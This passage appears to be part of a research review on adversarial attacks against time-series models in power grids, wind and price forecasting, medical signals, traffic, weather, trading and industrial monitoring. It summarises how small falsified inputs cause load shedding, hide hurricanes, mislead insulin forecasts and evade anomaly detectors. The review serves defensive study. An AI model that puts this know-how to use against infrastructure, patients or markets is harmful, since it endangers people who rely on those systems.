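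- If the encoder or decoder amplifies its own internal state from one step to the next, the bound can grow exponentially with the lookback window. Amplification of 5% per step becomes a factor of 60 over 84 steps.
- If the decoder is unstable when it feeds its predictions back into itself, the bound can grow exponentially with the horizon.
- The bound also grows with the square root of the number of values in the decoder's state.

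In small models trained on a noisy sine wave, the error under attack rose with the lengths of the window and the horizon. State size mattered much less than the bound allows. Raising it from 2 to 6 could have increased the error by 73%, but the measured error increased by less than 2%, from 4.04 to 4.11.

### Limits on location and frequency

Gu and colleagues attack classifiers with perturbations meant to be hard for people to see. Their attack concentrates on the shapelet, the stretch of a series that best distinguishes its class, and gives the rest of the series a tenth of the weight. It also removes slow waves from the perturbation, in this case the lowest quarter of its frequencies.

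These restrictions hardly reduced the damage. Over three datasets and three classifiers, the attack succeeded on 83% of series on average, compared with 81% for ordinary PGD, and its perturbations had an L2 length 10% to 36% smaller. The two attacks also use different loss functions, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the restrictions. Tests on heartbeat data changed each restriction separately. Allowing low frequencies changed the success rate only from 82.6% to 82.5%. Choosing a random stretch instead of the shapelet lowered it to 81.9% and increased the perturbations' L2 length by 15%. This is a weak test of whether location matters, because each stretch covered half the series, so a random one would usually overlap the shapelet.

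Gu and colleagues measured distances and frequencies but did not ask people whether they noticed the changes. Their restrictions limit how a perturbation looks, but don't ensure that an attacker could produce it in a live recording. The perturbation that misled the collimator classifier at CERN met that stricter condition, because each reading kept the same altered value in all 16 windows.

For forecasters, researchers have mostly used frequencies to strengthen attacks. *TSFAdv* describes a query-only attack that exploits the frequencies to which a forecaster is most sensitive. With 200 queries, the attack improved two measures of distortion in the forecast's shape by medians of 39% and 26%, but these are gains in attack performance, not increases over the clean error. *Fre-CW* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds a term to the attacker's loss that compares frequencies. On one transformer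 dataset, this moved a forecaster's output 45% of the way to the attacker's target, compared with 41% without the term. Neither paper's results show how much damage would remain if the attacker could use only certain frequencies.

### Does realism lower the curve or shift it?

Each added constraint rules out some perturbations, so the worst-case error at a given budget cannot increase. A larger budget may make up for any reduction. In the autoregressive example, an attack that must be consistent across windows causes as much squared error at ε = 0.1 as separate attacks on each window cause at ε = 0.067. A consistent attack at ε = 0.5 matches separate attacks at ε = 0.46. Consistency therefore raises the budget needed to cause a given error, by a proportion that shrinks as the budget grows, but does not cap the error.

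The shift for TimesNet appears to be much larger. If its added error grows at a rate between linear and quadratic in the budget, the consistent attack would have to change each value by 24% to 55% to match the error FGSM caused with 10%. Changes that large would be hard to hide in most series. A better consistent attack would narrow the gap.

An alarm can put a hard limit on the damage. Once the forecast error reaches the detector's threshold, a larger perturbation budget doesn't help an attacker who must avoid detection. Physical limits can have a similar effect. Network traffic, for example, can't fall below zero.

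Not knowing the future seems to limit the attacker less than having to be consistent. Not knowing the future lowered the attack's success rate by about 2% in Joe and colleagues' tests and reduced the added cost by about a third in the Milan data.

The much larger errors of foundation models under attack are a poor guide to how much realism reduces the damage. Zhang and colleagues' attacks multiplied TimesFM's error by about 34 on average, while Su and colleagues' consistent attack raised average errors by 10% to 26%. But Zhang and colleagues attacked each window separately, with budgets that may have reached a full standard deviation, and used different models, data and error measures. The two TimesNet results come closer to isolating the effect of consistency because they share a model, dataset and budget, but one model on one dataset is too little evidence for a standard reduction to apply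 to laboratory results.

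## How exposed are electricity and wind power forecasts?

Energy studies often state perturbation budgets in physical units, which makes their results easier to interpret. In simulations, temperature changes of up to 4°F (2.2°C) multiplied the error of electricity demand forecasts by six to eight. In the wind power experiment described earlier, wind speed changes of up to about 0.5 m/s raised a national model's error almost ninefold but hardly affected forecasts for single wind farms.

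### Weather data as a way in

Electricity demand, or load, depends partly on temperature, and wind power depends on wind speed, so models that forecast them use weather forecasts, which usually come from outside the operator's own systems. Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, point out that weather data lack rigorous cryptographic authentication and travel over external networks, where an attacker could intercept or alter them. This makes them easier to tamper with than the operator's own measurements.

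An attacker could also tamper with the observations used to produce a weather forecast. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) reports that this can change the extreme-weather forecasts of AI models like GenCast with little effect on the statistical properties of the observations. It criticises earlier attacks on renewable energy forecasts for assuming that the attacker can directly change past generation data or the forecasting system's output.

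Corrupting observations may be more realistic, but it gives the attacker less control over the power forecaster's input. The weather model turns the altered observations into a complete weather map, so the attacker can't choose the error at each point separately. The load and wind power experiments below assume an attacker who can choose each error separately.

### A few degrees of temperature

In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) trained three neural networks to forecast Swiss electricity load. The networks used past load, temperature forecasts for major cities, and indicators such as the hour and the day of the week. The attacker could change only the temperature forecasts and didn't know the networks' parameters.

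The researchers tried two attacks. The transfer attack used a substitute network trained on the same data. The query attack estimated gradients by slightly raising and lowering each temperature and observing how the forecast changed. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true load when the attacks changed temperatures by up to 4°F.

| Network | Clean | Transfer attack | Query attack |
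|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| LSTM | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

On the recurrent network, the query attack did about as much damage as a white-box attack. Keeping a model's parameters secret therefore gave little protection against an attacker who could query it freely.

With perturbations of up to 1°F (0.6°C), the recurrent network's forecast changed by more than 500 megawatts (MW) in some hours. With up to 5°F (2.8°C), Chen and colleagues observed errors of more than 1,200 MW. Swiss load is normally between 6,500 and 9,500 MW, so 500 MW is roughly 5% to 8% of the load and 1,200 MW is roughly 13% to 18%. These figures are for individual hours, so they give only a rough idea of how the average error grows.

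The networks received day-ahead temperature forecasts as inputs, so the clean errors already include the effect of ordinary mistakes in those forecasts. But Chen and colleagues didn't test random temperature errors of up to 4°F, or raise every temperature by 4°F at once. Some error in a load forecast is unavoidable when the temperature input is false, and raising every temperature equally would help separate this normal response to warmer or colder weather from adversarial weakness.

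Newer models are also vulnerable when the attacker changes the energy series itself. In the tests by Ma and colleagues described earlier, query-only attacks raised the MAE of all three pretrained forecasters by at least 16% on each of the three energy datasets.

### From a wrong forecast to a power cut

Grid operators use load forecasts to decide a day ahead which power stations will run, then adjust those stations' output the next day to match the actual load. If the forecast was too high, they pay for stations they didn't need. If it was too low, the running stations may be unable to meet demand, and operators may have to disconnect some customers (load shedding).

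Chen and colleagues simulated both outcomes on a simplified grid with seven generators and a total capacity of 11,900 MW. The operator kept a reserve of 3% of the forecast load.

When attacks raised the forecast slightly, the extra cost came mostly from starting more generators. Larger perturbations raised costs on some days by four to five times the normal hourly cost of about $72,000. If those increases cover a whole day, they equal 17% to 21% of the normal daily cost.

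Attacks that lowered the forecast were more serious. In a ten-week test with temperature changes of up to 4°F, load shedding occurred on 27% of days under the transfer attack and 31% under the query attack. On 90% and 86% of days, respectively, the running generators couldn't increase their output fast enough to follow the load. Chen and colleagues don't say how often this happened with clean forecasts, so the attacks may not have caused all of these failures.

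The reserve helps explain why a forecast error can have little effect up to a point and then cause a power cut. The average clean error of about 1.6% fits within a 3% reserve, but an error of 9% to 13% is at least three times the reserve. Still, most days passed without load shedding, perhaps because generators come in large units and those already running often have spare capacity.

The simplified grid could understate the danger because it has no power lines that could overload. It could also overstate the danger because the simulated operator can use only the generators chosen the day before, while a real operator may be able to update the forecast, start a fast generator or import electricity.

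*Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up, added power lines and used two standard test grids. The smaller grid has 14 connection points, called buses, and its generating capacity was more than 1.5 times the yearly peak load. Clean forecasts never led to load shedding. An attacker who knew the grid's layout and could change temperature data by up to 5°F caused load shedding on more than 100 of 122 days. Tampering with the forecast for only one bus caused it on more than 40 days.

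Larger temperature changes made load shedding more frequent whether or not the attacker knew the layout. But frequency was measured in days, so a brief, local cut counts the same as a large one. For the grid with 118 buses, the researchers give only a one-day example, in which the attack overloaded lines and caused some load shedding.

### Wind farms and weather maps

Heinrich and colleagues limited wind speed changes to 0.15 standard deviations, or about 0.5 m/s. A change of that size should never alter a turbine's output by more than 10% of its capacity, according to the power curve of a common German turbine. If a model's forecast changes by much more than that, the model is responding to something other than the physics of wind power.

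The researchers trained a separate LSTM for each of ten Australian wind farms and used a CNN to forecast the total output of Germany's wind turbines. Each model predicted power output for the next eight hours. The researchers also trained versions of both model types on perturbed data (adversarial training). The table shows the RMSE as a percentage of installed capacity.

| | Wind farms, ordinary training | Wind farms, adversarial training | Germany, ordinary training | Germany, adversarial training |
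|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 12.90% | 13.24% | 5.24% | 6.22% |
| Random noise | 13.01% | 13.29% | 5.22% | 6.21% |
| PGD | 15.30% | 14.99% | 46.18% | 7.77% |

PGD raised the error of the ordinarily trained national model by 41 percentage points, so it must have moved the forecasts by a root-mean-square distance of at least 41% of capacity, over four times the physical limit. The attacker could also steer the national forecast into almost any shape. On the TARS scale, where 0 means very vulnerable and 1 very robust, the national model scored at most 0.01 for each of four target shapes (rising, falling, flat and zigzag).

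The wind farm models scored at least 0.86 for the same targets. In one example, the forecast came close to the attacker's target only when the budget reached 3 standard deviations, or about 10 m/s. The altered wind speeds often had a similar shape to the resulting power forecast. Heinrich and colleagues interpret this as physically correct behaviour, meaning that the model predicted roughly the power the false wind would have produced.

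The national model was tested at only one perturbation budget, so it is unclear how much smaller a change could be and still do harm. The model's error might already be high at 0.1 m/s, or it might rise steeply only just below 0.5 m/s.

The negligible effect of random noise may not extend to real errors in weather forecasts. *Robustness of Deep Learning Models for PV Power Forecasting* (2026), a study of solar power, notes that robustness tests often use independent noise, whereas natural forecast errors are correlated. For example, if a storm arrives later than predicted, wind speeds can be wrong in the same direction across a whole region. Independent errors at thousands of points on a map largely cancel out, so a model that tolerates them could still be sensitive to a regional error of the same size.

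### The benefits and costs of adversarial training

Adversarial training reduced the national model's error under attack by 83% but raised its error on unperturbed data by 19%. It reduced the wind farm models' error under attack by only 2% and raised their error on unperturbed data by 3%.

Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. If the harm from a forecast error is proportional to the RMSE, adversarial training is better than ordinary training for the national model once about 2.5% of forecasts are under attack. For the wind farm models, that share is 52%.

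The test attacks had the same budget as those used in training, so the results don't show how well the protection would hold against changes of 1 m/s. Some individual national forecasts also remained easy to manipulate. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (Kortmann and Cramer, 2026) describes a similar trade-off between robustness and accuracy in earlier work on solar forecasts.

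### Does the number of inputs explain the difference?

Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the national model is fragile because its weather maps contain so many values, but the two kinds of model also differ in several other ways.

| | Wind farm models | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Wind speeds the attacker can change | 8 for the whole forecast | 42,500 for each forecast hour |
| Inputs the attacker can't change | 12 hours of measured power | None |
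| Architecture | Small LSTM | ResNet-34, a deep residual CNN |
| Training data per model | 16.5 months | About 5.2 months |
| Area | One wind farm in Australia | All of Germany |

The measured power could matter a great deal, because a wind farm's recent output is a good guide to its output in the next few hours and the attacker couldn't alter it. The national model had no such input. It also had far more inputs overall and less than a third as many months of training data, which makes it easier for a network to pick up accidental patterns.

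If sensitivity grew with the square root of the number of inputs, the national model would be about 73 times as sensitive as the wind farm models. PGD added 17 times as much error to the national model's forecasts as to the wind farm forecasts. This result doesn't test the theory, because the theory doesn't cover residual networks such as ResNet-34.

Adversarial training provides better evidence because it left the architecture, the number of inputs and the dataset unchanged. After this training, PGD added only 1.6 points to the national model's error, slightly less than the 1.8 points it added for the wind farm models. Many inputs may give an attacker more opportunities, but they don't make a forecaster fragile by themselves. Training the same CNN on coarser maps of Germany would test the effect of input size more directly.

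Heinrich and colleagues also suggest avoiding weather maps by scaling up robust forecasts for individual wind farms to a whole region. They didn't test whether this would be as accurate.

### Why a larger price error can cost less

More recent work shows that forecast error can be a poor indicator of economic damage. Kortmann and Cramer attacked a CNN that predicts the next day's hourly electricity prices in Germany from the previous day's prices and forecasts of load, wind and solar power. A simulated factory used the predicted prices to move production to the cheapest hours. The researchers increased the perturbation budget from 0 to 0.5 standardised units in steps of 0.025.

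The study compared two versions of BIM. The untargeted attack pushed the price forecast as far as possible from its clean values. The mirror attack was designed to make cheap hours look expensive and vice versa. Its target for each hour was on the opposite side of the day's average price from the clean forecast, and three times as far from that average. If the average was €100 and the clean forecast for one hour was €120, the target was €40.

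Both attacks moved the forecast further as the budget grew. The untargeted attack moved it two to three times as far as the mirror attack, but the mirror attack cost the factory more. An invented example shows how this can happen. A factory needs 3 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity over three hours and can use at most 2 MWh in any hour. The true prices match the clean forecast.

| Forecast | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Average change in forecast | Factory's actual bill |
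|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | €60 | €100 | €140 | €0 | €220 |
| Every price lowered | €20 | €60 | €100 | €40 | €220 |
| Order of prices reversed | €110 | €100 | €90 | €33 | €380 |

Lowering every forecast price by the same amount doesn't change which hours look cheapest, so the factory keeps its schedule. Reversing the order of the forecast prices makes it buy the most electricity when the true price is highest. It would have paid less by ignoring the forecast and using 1 MWh every hour, for a bill of €300.

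In the simulations, factories kept about 90% of their savings at perturbation budgets of up to 0.1, even under the mirror attack. At 0.5, the mirror attack eliminated the savings of the most flexible factories, while all of them kept more than 70% under the untargeted attack. Kortmann and Cramer consider 0.1 the largest perturbation that could go unnoticed. They base this on how the altered inputs look and did not test it with human observers or an automatic detector.

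They also simulated four industrial plants that use electricity to drive chemical reactions. The table compares each plant's normal savings in November 2024 with the extra cost the mirror attack caused.

| Plant | Savings without attack | Extra cost at ε = 0.05 | Extra cost at ε = 0.1 | Extra cost at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €1,200 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
| Chlorine and alkali | €9,000 | €100 | €600 | €8,000 |
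| Aluminium | €305,000 | €3,500 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
| Hydrogen | €896,000 | €10,100 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

At the aluminium and hydrogen plants, which use the most power, the extra cost grew roughly with the square of the perturbation budget. Doubling the budget from 0.05 to 0.1 made the extra cost four to five times as large, and the fivefold increase from 0.1 to 0.5 made it 19 to 24 times as large. This is probably because small perturbations change the order only of hours with similar prices, where a mistake costs little, while larger ones affect more hours with greater price differences between them.

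For the most flexible simulated factory, a perturbation budget of 0.5 almost eliminated the savings in winter but left some in summer. Solar power gives summer prices a strong daily pattern, which the mirror attack could not easily reverse.

A stronger attack could raise the factory's bill further, because neither version directly maximised it. Kortmann and Cramer also removed physically impossible values after each attack, such as solar power at night. On some days this undid much of the untargeted attack, which may have made that attack look less harmful. But both were white-box attacks, like those on the wind models, and a real attacker might do less damage.

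### When there is little room for error

A factory can still run with a slightly wrong price forecast, but grid operators have much less room for error when they restore power after a blackout. They may have to reconnect customers in stages through small local grids with limited generating capacity, and demand is often higher than usual at first. If they underestimate the load, they may be unable to carry out the next stage.

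Chao and colleagues simulated an attack on the load forecasts used to plan power restoration, using a modified test grid with 123 buses. The attack changed only the weather inputs with the largest gradients, which an attacker without the model's parameters could estimate by querying the model. The false forecasts made some stages of the restoration plan unworkable because the available power couldn't match the true load or the generators couldn't change their output quickly enough. Critical customers could then remain without power, which can't be inferred from the size of the forecast error alone.

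## Which other applications are most exposed?

Outside the energy sector, the strongest evidence of high exposure concerns weather forecasting. In one experiment, changes well within the normal uncertainty of weather data raised forecast temperatures by almost 25°C. The evidence doesn't support a full ranking of applications, partly because a large forecast error is only one component of exposure. There are four:

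- Sensitivity is the error that a perturbation of a given size causes.
- Access is what an attacker must control to change the input.
- Detection is the chance that a person or an automatic check notices the change.
- Cost is the harm that a wrong output does.

Even a very sensitive model is in little danger if nobody can alter its input. If someone can, even moderate sensitivity can be very dangerous when a single error would be disastrous. In the mobile network study, similar shifts in the forecast were far more expensive in one dataset than in the other, so sensitivity alone doesn't determine cost.

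### Heart traces

In 2020, Xintian Han and colleagues published an attack on a neural network that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). According to Medical Xpress (2020), the network misclassified 74% of normal recordings as atrial fibrillation after the attack, while two clinicians misread 1.4%.

The clinicians' result suggests that the perturbations didn't change the medical meaning of the traces, so it is fair to count the network's answers as errors. It also suggests that a clinician who checked every trace would catch nearly all of these errors. But *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019), the preprint of the study, points out that clinicians can't realistically review the huge number of ECGs that wearable devices record. Review therefore protects only the traces that someone checks.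 A bigger obstacle for the attacker is getting direct access to the data, which Han and colleagues acknowledged would be difficult with a real device.

Jia and Liao (2025), in *SCAR*, describe 10 microvolts as a standard limit for ECG perturbations that are meant to be invisible. That is about 1% of the height of a heartbeat's tallest peak, which is typically around 1 millivolt. They report that this limit is too small for an effective universal perturbation, a single pattern that works on many different traces, because heartbeats vary so much between people. They also argue that clinicians easily dismiss faint noise as a technical fault. Their own attack makes smooth changes that resemble a real heart condition, and is meant to be believable rather than invisible.

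For an attack of this kind, a limit in microvolts is a poor guide to the chance of detection, because a large change can look more natural than a small one. *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025) notes that altering the raw signal often produces physiologically implausible waveforms. Its method perturbs a compressed representation of the ECG and converts the result back into a trace. A limit on changes to that representation has no fixed equivalent in microvolts, so the perturbation budgets of the two studies are not comparable.

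### Brain signals

A brain–computer interface turns electrical signals from the scalp, called an electroencephalogram (EEG), into commands. *On the Vulnerability of CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs* (2019) reports that a version of FGSM reduced accuracy to below random guessing in most tests. In an example with ε = 0.05, the perturbation is barely visible.

Accuracy fell rapidly as ε grew and then levelled off, possibly because the attack used the classifier's own labels instead of the true ones. This can turn wrong answers into right ones, as in the 2019 benchmark.

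*Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022) compares the sizes of perturbations that fool EEG classifiers. FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack almost always succeeded, but the Carlini–Wagner perturbations had a much smaller L2 norm. The classifiers were therefore more sensitive than the sizes of the FGSM and PGD perturbations suggest.

As in other live attacks, the attacker can't wait for the complete signal before choosing a perturbation. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs* (2019) therefore proposes a universal perturbation, which the attacker can prepare in advance. The attacker must still insert it between the signal processing and the classifier, which requires control of the device or its software.

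*Tiny noise, big mistakes* (2020) applies prepared perturbations to spellers, which let people choose letters with their brain signals. In one example, a perturbation so small that the plot magnifies it tenfold made the speller produce an N instead of a Y. On another type of speller, the perturbation had an effect only when it lined up in time with the flashes that prompt the user. The harm could be serious for someone who relies on a speller to communicate, since changing a Y to an N could reverse their answer to a question.

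### Blood glucose

*Learning from the Good Ones* (2025) and *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (2024) simulate attacks on software that forecasts blood glucose for people with diabetes. A sensor sends readings to a phone app, and the attacker alters them so that the model predicts high glucose when the true level is normal or low. An insulin dose based on that forecast could push the person's glucose dangerously low.

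The false readings exceed 125 mg/dL if the person has been fasting, or 180 mg/dL two hours after a meal. These changes can be large; raising a fasting reading from 90 to 126 mg/dL increases it by 40%. A model that then forecasts high glucose may be responding correctly to false data, much as the wind farm models did. The rise in forecast error is therefore weak evidence of adversarial sensitivity. Comparing the attack with an increase of the same size in every reading would give a better measure.

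*Learning from the Good Ones* assumes the attacker can compromise the person's phone, which also gives them access to other data the model uses. The false values stay within the person's physiological limits, so a simple range check would miss them, and the simulated system includes a separate anomaly detector for this reason.

### Road traffic

Traffic models often combine readings from sensors across a road network, so one false reading can affect forecasts elsewhere. Liu and colleagues altered readings from 10% of the sensors in two networks, one in the San Francisco Bay Area and one in Los Angeles. The model predicted the next hour of traffic from the previous hour, in five-minute steps.

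Their headline degradation figure of 67.8% understates the damage because it divides the increase in error by the error under attack. The table divides by the error without an attack instead.

| Network | What the attacker used | Clean MAE | MAE under attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bay Area | The model's own forecast as reference | 1.98 | 6.13 | 211% |
| Bay Area | The true future as reference | 2.03 | 6.47 | 219% |
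| Bay Area | A substitute model | 1.98 | 4.56 | 131% |
| Los Angeles | The model's own forecast as reference | 6.35 | 7.94 | 25% |

The Bay Area forecasts were more sensitive by this measure, but they were still more accurate under attack than the Los Angeles forecasts. The choice of sensors mattered little. The MAE was 6.13 when Liu and colleagues picked the Bay Area sensors by their influence on the forecast and 5.90 when they picked them at random.

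They describe the perturbations as imperceptible, but each altered speed could change by half of the full range, which would be 40 mph on a scale from 0 to 80 mph. A sensor that reports a standstill while its neighbours report free-flowing traffic should be easy to spot. We would learn more about exposure from tests with smaller perturbation limits.

The paper also tested budgets of up to 90% of the range. The RMSE rose at first and then fell slightly. The paper suggests that clipping made the perturbations less varied, but the number of steps is a more likely reason for the plateau. The standard attack took five steps of 0.1. If these tests kept those settings, as the paper's description implies, the attack couldn't move any speed by more than 0.5, however large the budget.

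In theory, perturbation size (ε) and the number of altered sensors (η) can substitute for each other. Liu and colleagues prove that the squared shift in the forecast is at most a constant times ε²η, so altering four times as many sensors raises this limit as much as doubling ε. The constant can be very large because it grows exponentially with the number of layers in the network.

*Spatially Focused Attack against Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks* (2021) reports that altering one sensor can disrupt forecasts across a large network, and describes attacks on every sensor as unrealistic. Altering one sensor is much easier for an attacker, but it also leaves the operator with only one faulty sensor to find and ignore.

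### Weather forecasts

Machine-learned weather models start from a grid of current conditions, which weather centres compile from satellites, ground stations and other sources. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* attacks GenCast, a Google model, by adding noise to this grid two days before the target time. The paper limits the noise to a cautious estimate of the influence of one satellite among about 100.

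The attack targeted 100 randomly chosen cities. The table shows the average effect at the maximum noise level and how much extra noise the attack needed to produce an extreme forecast, meaning a deviation beyond the 99th percentile.

| Forecast | Noise increase needed for an extreme forecast | Chance of detection at that level | Effect of a 0.25% noise increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | About 0.08% | 3.07% | +30.7 m/s |
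| Temperature | About 0.08% | 2.96% | +24.6°C |
| Rain and snow over 12 hours | Under 0.05% | 0.20% | +221 mm |

The detection test checks whether the data are noisier than usual, and it assumes that the defender knows the normal amount of noise exactly. Real weather centres don't, so their chance of detecting an attack with the same test would probably be even lower. A check for suspicious patterns instead of extra noise might do better.

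The paper describes the attack as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, but the experiments limit the amount of noise, not the number of values that change, so the perturbation can affect all 65,160 grid points. The noise percentages are also ambiguous. A figure of 0.25% could mean that the added noise is 0.25% as large as the natural noise, or that it makes the total noise 0.25% larger. In the second case, the perturbation can be about 7% as large as the natural noise, which is still small but almost 30 times as large as in the first case, because independent errors combine through their squares (√(1 + 0.07²) ≈ 1.0025).

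An attacker could also hide a real disaster. In a test on data from before Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the attack moved the predicted landfall away from New Orleans. In another test, it removed Cyclone Amphan's heavy rain from the forecast for the target region. Missed warnings like these are harder to catch than false ones, because a weather centre could check every extreme forecast against a traditional physics-based model, but a forecast of calm weather wouldn't trigger the check.

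The argument that weather forecasting is exposed is weakest on the attacker's access. The experiments altered the model's finished input grid, but a satellite operator controls only some of the data that go into it. The attacker also needs the model's parameters, although many leading weather models are public. Without the parameters, an attack that needed 1,000 queries would take about 500 days on a system that issues a forecast every 12 hours. The attacker might also have to keep falsifying data until people act on the forecast, because new observations keep arriving.

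The atmosphere is sensitive to small changes, so part of the effect could be physically realistic. Running the same altered grid through a physics-based model would show how much of the error comes from GenCast.

Other recent attacks suggest that the problem isn't unique to GenCast. In *Forecasting Fails* (2025), an attack made a model's forecast closer to the weather 120 hours ahead than to the true weather 24 hours ahead. That attack had no limit on the perturbation, so it doesn't measure sensitivity. In another test, changes confined to South America substantially altered the forecast for that region. *FABLE* (2025) criticises earlier attacks on energy forecasts for ignoring the spatial structure of weather data. Ignoring that structure can make an attack easier to notice, because an altered temperature may disagree with those around it.

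### Trading

A trader can change the input to other traders' models without breaking into their systems. Many of these models read the order book, a public list of offers to buy and sell a share at various prices. *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2020) simulates an attacker who adds extra orders to the book.

Their models read one minute of data and predict whether the price will rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. The input is the average price in the order book, weighted by the number of shares at each price. Suppose the book contains 100,000 shares at an average of $9.00, and an attacker offers 400 more at $9.05. The average rises by

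400 × 0.05 / 100,400 ≈ $0.0002

The attacker needs $3,620 to back these orders. Moving the average twice as far takes about twice as much money, so the perturbation budget is effectively a sum of money. The attacker also can't push the average beyond the prices already in the visible part of the order book.

Goldblum and colleagues capped this capital at $100,000. The table compares their attack with random orders worth more than $2 million. The last two columns show averages for successful attacks. The MLP is a standard feed-forward neural network.

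| Share | Model | Clean accuracy | Random orders | Attack | Capital | Share of order book |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Linear | 34.7% | 34.4% | 16.7% | $26,808 | 0.4% |
| Ford | MLP | 36.6% | 33.1% | 7.2% | $24,055 | 0.4% |
| Ford | LSTM | 36.4% | 35.5% | 21.8% | $10,340 | Under 0.1% |
| Nvidia | Linear | 34.2% | 37.5% | 29.0% | $53,805 | 2.5% |
| Nvidia | MLP | 35.7% | 34.4% | 27.6% | $49,556 | 2.4% |
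| Nvidia | LSTM | 37.1% | 35.9% | 35.6% | $5,327 | Under 0.1% |

Random orders lowered the MLP's accuracy on Ford by 3.4 points, which is more than its 3.2-point advantage over guessing, which would be right 33.3% of the time. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that random orders barely impair the models. The loss is small compared with the attack's 29 points, but it could still make the model worthless to a trader.

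Nvidia was harder to attack because its shares cost about $180 at the time, compared with $9 for Ford. With $100,000, an attacker could order about 11,000 Ford shares but only 555 Nvidia shares. Nvidia also had about a fifth of Ford's trading volume, so each share moved the average by a larger step. The attack calculates fractional orders and then rounds them, which works badly when the steps are large. A search designed for whole numbers might find more weaknesses.

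The attacks in the table are unrealistic because the attacker knows the model's parameters and sees the whole minute of data before placing any orders. Goldblum and colleagues therefore also tested universal patterns of orders, which they prepared on past data. A pattern made for the MLP on Ford data took up 0.8% of the order book. It produced the attacker's chosen prediction on 36% of the inputs that the MLP had classified correctly, and on 40% of those that the LSTM had classified correctly, even though it wasn't designed for the LSTM. The LSTM therefore probably seemed to resist the direct attack because its gradients were hidden.

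The orders are small, and they cost the attacker less than $1 on average because few trades take place within a minute. The greater risk to the attacker is legal, because some of the computed patterns resemble spoofing. Spoofing is placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, and it has been illegal in the United States since 2010. The victim's losses are uncertain because the experiments measured wrong predictions rather than trading losses.

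The size of an order can be a poor measure of how much it changes a model's input. Suppose an order book lists offers of 500 shares at $9.01, 800 at $9.03 and 300 at $9.04. An offer of one share at $9.02 would become the second entry and push the offers of 800 and 300 down a place. The average price, weighted by shares, would hardly move, but a model that takes the list entry by entry would receive a very different input. *Towards Robust Representation of Limit Orders Books for Deep Learning Models* (2021) uses minimum-size orders at empty prices to test how models respond to such subtle changes.

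In *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020), the attacker instead alters the data stream that a trading program receives. The cost of placing orders no longer limits the perturbation, but the attacker has to gain control of the stream.

### Industrial monitoring

In industry, a wrong output can mean a missed alarm. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers on data from a simulated chemical plant with 52 sensors and 28 types of fault. They varied the perturbation budget in small steps, so their accuracy curve is unusually detailed. The table shows the results for an MLP with a clean accuracy of 89%, with budgets in standard deviations.

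| ε | Random noise | FGSM | FGSM on a substitute model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 89% | 60% | 65% |
| 0.03 | 88% | 54% | 54% |
| 0.06 | 76% | 51% | 50% |
| 0.09 | 62% | 49% | 47% |
| 0.15 | 54% | 48% | 39% |
| 0.30 | 50% | 46% | 31% |

Two-thirds of the accuracy loss under FGSM occurred at the smallest perturbation budget, which let each reading change by at most 1.5% of a standard deviation. A test that started at ε = 0.1 would have missed the steepest part of the curve.

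From ε = 0.06 upwards, attacking a substitute model did more damage than attacking the real one. The direct attack was missing harmful perturbations, so its nearly flat curve doesn't mean that accuracy had stopped falling. An attacker needs access to the plant's data network to collect the system's inputs and outputs for training the substitute.

Even without an attacker, random changes of 0.09 standard deviations lowered the classifier's accuracy by 27 points. Accuracy doesn't distinguish a missed fault from a misidentified one, although a missed fault is usually more dangerous because nobody investigates it.

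Plants often have separate detectors that look for unusual data. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) tested 11 of them on the same simulated process and on a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium. The disturbances imitate cyberattacks, but Blakely didn't optimise them to evade the detectors. Blakely allowed each detector false alarms on 0.1% of readings, or about three a day. The table shows the share of altered readings that the best detector of each kind flagged, for moderate disturbances that stay within the plant's normal limits.

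| Disturbance | Real plant, statistical | Real plant, neural | Simulator, statistical | Simulator, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow sensor drift with gaps | 100% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Control loop made unstable | 100% | 1% | 100% | 90% |
| Small changes to settings | 100% | 12% | 100% | 1% |
| False oscillation in flow | 6% | 1% | 100% | 34% |
| Replay of earlier readings | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

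For most of these disturbances, the neural detectors did far worse on the real plant than on the simulator. The two processes also differ physically, so simulation may not be the cause. Still, good results on this simulator are weak evidence that a detector will work elsewhere.

Larger disturbances were generally easier to detect, but their form mattered too. No detector flagged replayed readings, which are genuine values from an earlier time. One statistical detector measures only how quickly readings change, so it couldn't detect a constant shift of any size. On the real plant, it performed no better than chance against such shifts at any of the four severity levels. An attack with a low detection rate could still be noticed, because a few flagged readings may be enough to alert an operator.

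An attacker who can alter several sensors can also try to hide physical sabotage. *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (2019) counts how many readings an attacker would have to falsify at a water plant. Hiding an attempt to run one tank dry took a single false reading, but hiding a combined attack on a tank's inflow and overflow took ten. The number of sensors an attacker controls can therefore limit the attacker more than the size of each change does.

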